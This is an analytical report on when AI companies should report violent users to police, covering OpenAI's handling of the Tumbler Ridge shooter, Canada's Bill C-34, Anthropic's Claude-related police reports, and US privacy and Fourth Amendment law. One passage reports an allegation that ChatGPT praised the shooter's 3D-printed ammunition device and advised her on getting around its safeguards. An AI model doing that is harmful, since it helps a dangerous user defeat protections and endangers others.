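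British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has tested the allegation, but if it is right, executives overruled the people who had studied the account, which is worse than a disagreement among reviewers.

About eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people. OpenAI contacted the police only after her name became public. It then searched for her name and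 found a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It reported that account to the police too.

She was using the second account within months of the ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI wrote in a court filing that she complained about ChatGPT's autumn 2025 updates, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If OpenAI's account is accurate, refusals drove her away, as they did the operator of the virology platform. OpenAI had not reported her to the police, so a report could not have been the reason she cut back.

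OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and had advised her on getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Both claims could be true, since a model can refuse many requests and still answer some it should not. The refusals are also relevant to the decision not to report her, because hundreds of refusals on one account are a good reason for someone to read it. OpenAI's totals combine her two accounts, so the number of refusals its reviewers could have known about in June is unclear.

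### What the threshold demanded

The June 2025 threshold required reviewers to find planning, not just violent thoughts, and to believe that the user was serious and likely to act soon. A user who described shootings in detail could meet none of these conditions if reviewers thought she was writing fiction. Even if they thought she was serious, they could still not be convinced that she was likely to act soon.

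A company has sensible reasons to set such a high threshold for reporting. People write to chatbots about violence because they are angry, frightened, curious or working on a novel, and reviewers see only the text. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the "vast majority" who use its tools responsibly. Police can also do more about an attack planned for Friday than about a general impression that someone is dangerous. A policy of reporting only emergencies is also easy to explain to users.

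The reviewers may have applied the threshold correctly. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, an attack eight months later was not imminent in June, and Van Rootselaar may not yet have decided to carry one out. The threshold would then be at fault, because it did not cover a person who was slowly becoming dangerous.

Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if the developer will be able to see when it does. In the earlier rule for sharing, p is the probability that a suspicion is right, B is the benefit of a correct report and C is the harm of a wrong one. Suppose that a developer which waits has a chance s of seeing clear evidence later, in time to report a dangerous user. Reporting now is better than waiting when

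p > C / ((1 − s)B + C)

If B is 20 times C and the developer would see the later evidence 90% of the time, it should report now only if p is above 33%. If the developer would never see it, the threshold falls to about 5%. The formula assumes that a late report helps as much as an early one and that waiting never produces a false alarm. Both assumptions favour waiting, so the real threshold would be somewhat lower.

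Banning a user greatly reduces the developer's chance of noticing later signs of danger, because it can no longer read what that person writes unless it recognises a new account. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without reporting her, it gave up its best chance of noticing that the danger had become imminent, and nobody else had been told to look. A developer that bans someone over violence should therefore assume, when deciding whether to report them, that it will not get another chance.

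It is much less clear what the police would have done with a report in June. They might have visited her, spoken to her family and asked about guns in the house, or found nothing they could act on. Giansante notes that the authorities are still investigating the mental health support she received and her access to weapons at home. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the shooting. That is possible, but a police visit eight months earlier could also have had no lasting effect.

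### The revised criteria

O'Leary wrote in her February letter that OpenAI had moved to its current, more flexible referral criteria, which don't require a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria.

| Standard | What reviewers have to find | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" | OpenAI did not refer it |
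| OpenAI since the revision | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user has not stated a target, means or time | OpenAI says it would refer it |
| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, in circumstances a regulator would specify | Probably covered, depending on the regulator's guidelines |

With the change from "planning" to "risk", the criteria can cover someone who buys a rifle and writes a farewell message but never mentions a date. A reviewer can point to planning in a conversation but has to make a judgement about the person to assess risk, so the new criteria are harder to apply consistently. It is also harder for an outsider to check whether OpenAI followed them. OpenAI kept the word "imminent" when it described the policy in April, so reviewers still have to judge whether an attack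 is close, but they may now infer this from the user's behaviour.

O'Leary said only that OpenAI had made the changes in "the past several months", so some of them probably came before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. When a developer lowers its threshold for referrals, it should review recent bans for violence, starting with the cases in which staff disagreed, which would be few and would have included Van Rootselaar's.

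OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account to the police today is also hard to evaluate, because everyone involved now knows what happened. OpenAI could test it by disguising the details of several hundred accounts it banned for violent content in 2025 and giving them to reviewers who don't know which one was the shooter's. This would show both whether the reviewers picked out her account and how many others they would have sent to the police.

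O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Better detection of returning users may be the most valuable of these, because it raises s in the formula above without requiring OpenAI to report anyone on weaker evidence.

### What one missed case cannot show

Van Rootselaar's messages look like an obvious warning now because she went on to kill people. But most people who trigger a warning are harmless, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, and nobody hears about the accounts that looked just as alarming but were not followed by violence.

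Suppose OpenAI banned 500 accounts in a year that seemed as worrying as hers. If she was the only one of those users who went on to attack anyone, a rule that referred her to the police would also have referred 499 people who attacked no one. Only 0.2% of the referrals would have been right, far below the 5% threshold in the example above. If 25 of the 500 went on to attack someone, the rule would have met that threshold and been just about worthwhile. The public does not know which case is closer to the truth, and OpenAI may not know either, since it rarely learns what banned users do next.

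Several figures would help to settle the question:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed and banned for violence | How many people a looser rule could affect |
| Banned but unreferred users who later attacked someone | How many dangerous users the threshold misses |
| Attackers whose accounts no system had flagged | How many the developer fails to notice at all |
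| Result of each referral, such as no action, a welfare check, an arrest or a conviction | How often referrals are mistaken, and whether correct ones help |
| Time from flag to referral | Whether warnings arrive early enough to be useful |

OpenAI could publish the first and last of these from its own records. For the others, the police would have to tell it what became of each referral and check, after an attack, whether the attacker had used a chatbot. An arrest is also an imperfect measure of success, because a welfare check that gets someone into treatment may prevent a shooting without anyone being charged.

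### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not reveal which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the total does not show whether the revised criteria led to more referrals.

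Even so, the number works out to a little over two referrals a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI is evidently not reporting everyone its software flags, and a caseload of that size, spread across many countries, should not overwhelm the police.

However, OpenAI volunteered reports about users more often in three months than governments asked it for the content of users' conversations in six. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. A referral may contain less than a full conversation, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI publishes the number of requests of each type every six months, and could easily do the same for referrals.

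To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

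The Brazilian case may well be a success, but a court has not yet decided what the farmer intended. Without the replies, investigators would struggle to tell whether he had raised the subject of killing or was answering a question. Judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter in which it counted the 200 referrals.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will describe how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans, referrals by country or the results of referrals. The October announcement also included tighter limits on practical weapons information for users under 18, which Constantin (2026) covered in *ChatGPT teen safety*.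 Those limits might have affected Van Rootselaar, who had told ChatGPT that she was a minor.

### The lawsuits over failure to warn

Families of the victims first sued OpenAI in California in April 2026 (CBC News' *Families of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting victims suing OpenAI in California*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then filed its own suit. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter. The aiding and abetting claim depends on what ChatGPT told her, so it could succeed even if OpenAI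 had no duty to call the police.

OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. It argues that the police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Its point about causes is fair. To win their failure-to-warn claims, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that a report in June would have made a difference, which depends largely on what Canadian institutions knew and would have done.

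The company has also asked the court to dismiss the cases. It filed dozens of motions in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and another on 7 December, after the plaintiffs amended their complaints. In the December motion, it argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient killed a woman he had told his therapist he would kill.

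OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has never met them, so it cannot know them as a therapist knows a patient. But its staff had read this user's messages and debated whether to call the police, which is far more attention than most customers get. The therapist's duty also usually requires an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar named nobody in June, the plaintiffs will need a broader duty than the one in Tarasoff, and a court may hesitate to create one that would apply to every chatbot company.

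No court had ruled on the question by 7 December. The public may soon know more about what OpenAI's reviewers saw, because on 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with weapon-making instructions and other people's names redacted. The complete logs remain sealed while the two sides negotiate. Lawyers choose excerpts to win a case, so the full June conversations would be a much better guide to whether the reviewers decided reasonably.

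### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026. The bill covers large AI chatbots as well as social media, and it would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) has two main provisions on users who might hurt someone.

One is a crisis protocol. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is staffed by humans and available at that moment. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, so another recommendation would probably have achieved little. Interrupting the conversation and offering a person to talk to might have worked better.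 But the requirement applies only when a user expresses such an intention, and a company could argue that someone who presents a shooting as fiction has not done so.

The other provision would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information to provide and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower standard than OpenAI's, since it requires only a suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. The commission could still narrow it when specifying the circumstances for notification.

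Bill C-34 does not require companies to report anyone. The word "should" in the guidelines is only advice, and the bill says companies do not have to search their services for harmful content, so a company could receive fewer warnings by searching less. The government might be able to require reporting without another law, because the bill would let it regulate how chatbots must handle users who express an intention to kill, and that power is arguably wide enough to include calling the police. The guidelines could still become influential if courts used them to judge whether a company had been negligent.

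Companies would also have to submit a digital safety plan describing any criteria they use for notifying police, how many notifications they made, which agencies received them and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would normally learn how many reports OpenAI had made and to which police forces, which is more than it has published so far. The listed requirements do not include the results of those reports, so the plans would not show how often companies were wrong.

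Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects a violent short story as expression but not a threat of violence, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which a user has written. The protection against unreasonable search restrains the state, so it applies less clearly when a company decides on its own to report a customer. The more firmly the government directs companies to report, the stronger the argument that they are searching on its behalf, which may be one reason to prefer guidelines to a legal duty. The commission would have to consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression when writing the guidelines.

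By 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate has been about banning under-16s from social media and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so the bill is likely to pass in some form. Setting up the regulator is expected to take 18 months after the bill passes, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Official guidelines on police reports are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2028.

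### Calls for a stronger duty, and for a weaker one

Danielle Giansante argued for enforceable reporting obligations in May, before the government introduced Bill C-34. She was expressing her own views on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. She pointed out that banks must report suspicious payments and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, while AI companies set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong. Eby has also called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report. The bill would give companies an outside standard, but it would not meet Giansante's main demand because companies could still ignore that standard.

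Giansante also rejected a proposal from local chambers of commerce to ban children under 16 from using AI tools. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time, and such a ban would not address what a company should do about a dangerous adult. Other critics want stronger rules for the chatbots themselves. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, wants companies to have to recognise signs of distress, direct users to help and end the conversation. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown worries more about chatbots that agree with whatever a user says, which can be dangerous for someone with delusions. If chatbots stopped encouraging such users, some cases might never reach a reviewer.

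Civil liberties groups worry that the bill already goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a column in the Epoch Times, warns that the bill would make chatbot companies intermediaries between their users and the police. Unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies strong reason to be overcautious. This objection is strongest against the crisis protocol, which is binding. A company that fears a fine might interrupt anyone who writes about killing, including a novelist or a frightened relative of a violent man. The fines give companies less reason to over-report to the police while the guidelines are only advisory, but that would change if Parliament made reporting compulsory.

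The digital rights group OpenMedia asked the committee in November to make the commission more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Independence matters especially for the police guidelines, because a government under pressure after another shooting could push for a very low threshold for reporting.

The committee could strengthen the bill without forcing companies to report on weak evidence. It could require them to consider a police referral whenever they ban someone for violent content, record their reasons if they decide against one, and have a second person review the case if staff disagree. The commission could then inspect a sample of these decisions, including cases where no shooting followed. This rule would have required OpenAI to record in June 2025 why it was not calling the police, before anyone knew what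 Van Rootselaar would do.

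## Claude users reported to police, and the law on access to chats

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter without telling the police. In August and September 2026, Anthropic did report two Claude users to the police for allegedly threatening gun violence. It made both reports without a court order, and neither user is accused of attacking anyone. A US privacy law limits when a company can make such reports, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers chatbots. The US Constitution may also limit what police and prosecutors can do with the information.

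### The San Francisco and Florida reports

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man allegedly told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), citing a local news site, the San Francisco Standard, says that Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard that he had been joking.

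About six weeks later, at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the arrest report, says that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

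| | San Francisco | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first message to report | Nearly four days | Less than five days |
| Known review steps | Anthropic mentioned only its "safeguards process" | Automated flag, then a human review team |
| User's explanation | A joke | A diary |
| Outcome | Account banned, no arrest or charge by 4 September | Arrest and a felony charge, with a first court hearing set for 2 November |

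Anthropic's delay in August is hard to reconcile with a belief that an attack was imminent. If the man had been serious, he could have reached the office on Monday. Anthropic has not said whether its staff saw the messages on Friday or only after the weekend. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that the employee who spoke to the police was not worried for his own safety but wanted them to document the incident. But such threats are not always empty. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

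The different outcomes do not show that the Florida threat was more serious. Florida law punishes written threats to kill people or carry out a mass shooting with up to 15 years in prison. The law applies to messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a court may have to decide whether a private chat with a machine qualifies because the company's staff can read it. The diary explanation could also matter under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. Someone who thought that nobody would read the words may not have consciously disregarded that risk.

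The August report was one of several. San Francisco police records show that Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices at least nine times in 2026, and that five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service. In all five, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

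On 29 July, a user told Claude that they would bring explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the user the next day, after the time for the attack had passed, although its analyst did not consider the threat credible. In June, a man in Oklahoma who could not get a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee considered this threat credible after a background check found a history of violence. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic had done the right thing, and he still uses Claude.

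Reporting a doubtful threat can be reasonable, because police may already know something about the user or receive another complaint later. But the report creates a record that names the user. Journalists who obtained the San Francisco records contacted at least three of the users, so their chats reached the press as well as the police. A developer whose staff doubt a threat could describe it to police first and name the user only if police see a reason to pursue it.

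Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters. South Korean police then visited him and found no dangerous materials.

### What Anthropic publishes about its decisions

Anthropic has published two different descriptions of when it may disclose users' data without a legal order. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death", as quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Its broader privacy policy lets Anthropic share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", a phrase that doesn't require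 the harm to be imminent. A user who read only the first policy might expect Anthropic to report far fewer people.

Neither description explains how staff reach a decision. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for such explanations in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about how they approach violent content. Their November 2026 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is titled *AI Accomplices?*. Brinsa, who discusses the paper, complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that it doesn't report.

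Meta runs its own chatbot and has also released open-weight models, whose use it cannot monitor. A company that offers both should tell users which conversations its staff can see, because a single policy on violence could mislead users about one of the two.

Anthropic could answer most of Brinsa's questions without helping dangerous users. It would have to keep secret the phrases that trigger its software, but it could publish how many people must approve a report, what their qualifications are and how soon they aim to act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the August case was "our safeguards process working as intended", but without a published target, people outside the company can't tell whether the process was meant to take four days.

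### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages and files that people keep on companies' computers. Under its general rule, as reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, a company that provides a communication or remote computing service to the public "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of its customers' communications. The act separately restricts when a company can give a government body account records, such as a customer's name and email address.

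"Contents" includes information about a message's meaning as well as its exact words. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told the police in the August case that the user was going to kill everyone at the company, but did not give them the transcripts. This was still a disclosure of contents. It may also have been the worst way to limit the disclosure, because the police learned the most alarming interpretation of the chat and could not check it. A short excerpt with the surrounding replies would have been fairer to the man and more useful to the police.

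The act's most important exception for threats lets a provider disclose contents or account records to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider can be wrong about the danger and still meet this test. The exception fits best when a user describes a plan to harm a particular person. In the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), for example, a man allegedly gave ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

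The emergency exception fits Anthropic's July report much less well. By the time Anthropic went to the police, the afternoon of the threatened bombing had passed and its analyst doubted that the threat was credible. Anthropic may still have believed that the user could try again, but it would have more trouble explaining why disclosure could not wait for a warrant.

Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It does not require an emergency, so it is useful against customers who defraud or hack the provider, including resellers that open accounts with stolen credit cards. A bomb threat against Anthropic's offices could also qualify. A threat to shoot its chief executive is less clearly covered, although the company could argue that it has a right to operate safely. The exception would not cover the Florida report, because the sheriff's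 office does not belong to Anthropic.

A provider may also disclose contents with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. When the Oklahoma man wrote to customer support, Anthropic was the recipient, so it could presumably consent to disclosing the message. It is less clear whether Anthropic is also the recipient of a message to Claude. If it is, the act would hardly restrict what Anthropic does with the contents of any chat. Anthropic might instead argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy, but a court may doubt that someone who calls Claude a diary knowingly agreed to be reported to the police.

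Each year, the attorney general must tell Congress the number of accounts whose contents the Justice Department received under the emergency exception, and summarise the reasons for disclosure in investigations that ended without charges. The report covers disclosures to the FBI but not those to local forces, such as the San Francisco police.

### Does the act cover chatbots?

The 1986 definitions do not fit AI services neatly. According to Lawfare, the act covers two kinds of provider. Electronic communication services, such as email, let users send and receive messages. Remote computing services offer the public computer storage or processing. Pervaiz (2026) examines how these definitions apply to AI and notes that other surveillance laws also depend on them, so a ruling about chatbots would affect those laws too.

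A judge might find that a chatbot is not an electronic communication service, because its users send their messages to a machine that the provider runs. Courts have held that a shop does not become such a service just because customers can write to it through its website. A chatbot seems to fit the definition of a remote computing service better, since the user sends text for the company's computers to process and the company stores the result.

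However, the act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider holds them solely to provide storage or processing and is not authorised to access them to provide other services. An AI developer may use chats to train new models or to look for misuse. In 2024, a California appeals court held on similar grounds that the act did not protect content on Snapchat and Meta's services, because the companies could use it for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court agreed to review that decision. If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, the developers that examine conversations most closely would be the freest to disclose them.

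Investigators and developers often behave as if the act applies. Stanford CIS (2026) analysed an affidavit in which a federal agent sought data from OpenAI under the act's sections on compelled disclosure. This suggests that the agent considered OpenAI a covered provider, but the agent's view does not bind a court. Colorado Lawyer argues that the act probably also prevents people in civil lawsuits from subpoenaing AI companies for the contents of chats.

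If the act does not apply, a developer could choose to give police a conversation even when there is no emergency, if its own promises and other privacy laws allowed it. Police might also try to demand the contents with a subpoena, which a judge does not have to approve first. Users would then rely for protection on the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government.

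Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats is an open question, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 privacy conference. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Speakers at the conference argued that the doctrine should not apply to chats and that police should generally need a warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, write that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* never mentions AI but undercuts the argument that users surrender their privacy by typing into a company's system.

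### When a company's search becomes the government's

A private company can search its customers' messages for its own reasons without violating the Fourth Amendment. The amendment applies if the company acts as the government's agent, or if police search further than the company did.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. They called federal drug agents, who looked inside and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant, because they learned nothing new by looking at what the employees had already found, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

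In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found that one image attached to an email matched a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email and its four attachments to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports under US law. An analyst there opened the email and all the attachments. A federal appeals court held that the centre was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. Nobody at AOL had read the email, which could have contained private matters unrelated to the image.

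In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched all four of Wilson's attachments to images that Google employees had previously identified as child abuse, but nobody at Google opened the attachments. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the officer had gone beyond Google's search, because he learned exactly what the pictures showed, and it overturned Wilson's conviction. But in 2020 a different appeals court had allowed police to open files in similar circumstances.

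If the Fourth Amendment protects chats, then under these cases it matters legally whether a person reviews a conversation before the developer reports it. In Florida, Anthropic's staff had read the flagged messages, so deputies who read them would have learned little that Anthropic did not already know. If Anthropic had also sent months of unread conversations, the deputies might have needed a warrant to read those.

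The argument for requiring a warrant is probably stronger for a chat that only a classifier has flagged than for the images in Wilson. Matching software detects copies of something a person has already seen, whereas a classifier estimates the meaning of new writing, so an officer who opens the chat may find that it is fiction.

### Why a duty to scan could weaken prosecutions

Developers monitor users for their own reasons, such as keeping customers safe and protecting their reputations, and this helps prosecutors. US law does not currently require developers to report violent threats, as The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out. If Congress required every AI company to scan conversations for threats, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any reason to suspect a particular user. A court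 that agreed might exclude the conversation from the trial, along with other evidence police found because of it.

Suppose 100 users a year commit crimes that their chats would help to prove, and that voluntary scanning catches 60 of them while a legal duty to scan would catch 90. If courts then excluded the evidence in more than a third of those 90 cases, prosecutors would have fewer usable cases than before. The evidence in all 90 would be at risk of exclusion, because companies that used to scan by choice would now be scanning under a legal duty.

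The government would have some good replies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches but upheld them because of the need for safe trains. A court might accept a similar argument about mass shootings, although scanning everyone's private conversations is much more intrusive than testing railway staff after a crash. Even if a court struck the law down, evidence gathered in its first few years might still be admissible, since police can generally rely in good faith on a law that no court has yet rejected. A warning could also help stop an attack even if the evidence were later excluded from a trial.

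Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring companies to report certain threats they find, but not to look for them. Companies would still decide whether to search, but they would have an incentive to search less, as under Canada's Bill C-34. A report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, proposes requiring developers to publish and follow a policy on violent threats, with no general duty to monitor. People would review any referral to the police, and the threat would have to be credible, specific and imminent. This would leave developers free to decide whether to scan, and make their process easier to check.

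Informal pressure can create the same legal problem as a written duty. Some of the drug tests in Skinner were optional, but the government had made clear that it wanted the railways to run them and share the results. If officials privately pressed an AI company to scan for particular users, a court might therefore treat its "voluntary" scanning as the government's. A defendant would first have to discover the pressure. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, sent freedom of information requests about government influence over AI companies to authorities in five countries, and all of them declined.

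### Compelled disclosure

Police can also obtain chats through a legal order, which protects the user more than a company's own report does. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. OpenAI provides only the data the order specifies, and normally notifies the user first unless the law forbids it.

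OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the figures for July to December 2025:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| Content, such as prompts and replies | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |

The table leaves out national security requests, which US law allows OpenAI to publish only as a range. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of these requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The total could therefore be anywhere from the number in the table to nearly twice that.

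OpenAI does not explain why some requests led to no disclosure. It may have rejected them, the police may have withdrawn them, or it may have had no matching data. But the low figure for emergencies suggests it did not simply accept an officer's word. Its policy requires the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for a legal order and say how the data would prevent harm. When OpenAI itself decides there is an emergency, no outsider asks it these questions before it contacts the police.

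Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, and emergency requests nearly tripled. The totals are still tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size, but they leave out chats that police find without asking OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which the suspect let police search a phone, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

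A developer could voluntarily give the police the threatening messages and the details they need to find the user, then preserve the rest of the account but withhold it until they obtain a warrant. OpenAI's policy already allows police to ask it to preserve data for 90 days and to extend this for another 90. In the Florida case, deputies could have acted on the two messages immediately while a judge decided whether they needed the user's other conversations. Preserving the account would also help a user whose other chats supported an innocent explanation, since OpenAI or Anthropic could not delete those chats in the meantime.

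### Faster lawful access in Europe and Canada

The case for voluntary reporting depends partly on how long police would otherwise have to wait for a user's data. Lawful access means the legal powers governments use to obtain private communications and data. Police want these powers to work faster because a threat may come from an account in one country held by a company in another, and the user may act before the legal request reaches the company.

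The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, is meant to solve this problem. It lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The European Commission estimated that requests through traditional legal assistance took ten months on average. A prosecutor can approve an order for a customer's name, but an order for the contents of messages needs a judge's approval.

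This could change how European police get chats from OpenAI, whose Irish company serves users in most of Europe. Under its January 2026 policy, OpenAI generally sends foreign police through government-to-government channels. But it is unclear whether the regulation covers chatbots. If a service doesn't let users communicate with each other, the regulation covers it only if data storage is a "defining component" of the service, and this condition is likely to cause arguments like those over the US act.

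Civil liberties groups worry that faster orders leave less time to stop a bad one. In an emergency, a company may have to hand over data within eight hours, while the authorities in its country have 96 hours to object to the data being used. By the time they object, the police in the other country may already have read the messages.

In Canada, Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025, would have let police demand, without a warrant, some basic facts about a customer from anyone who provides services to the public. After heavy criticism, the government introduced a narrower proposal, Bill C-22, in March 2026. As introduced, it would let police make demands without a warrant only to telecommunications companies, and only to confirm whether they serve a particular customer. Police who wanted to know who held a chatbot account would still need a judge's order, but they would have to show only reasonable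 grounds to suspect a crime, a lower standard than reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred.

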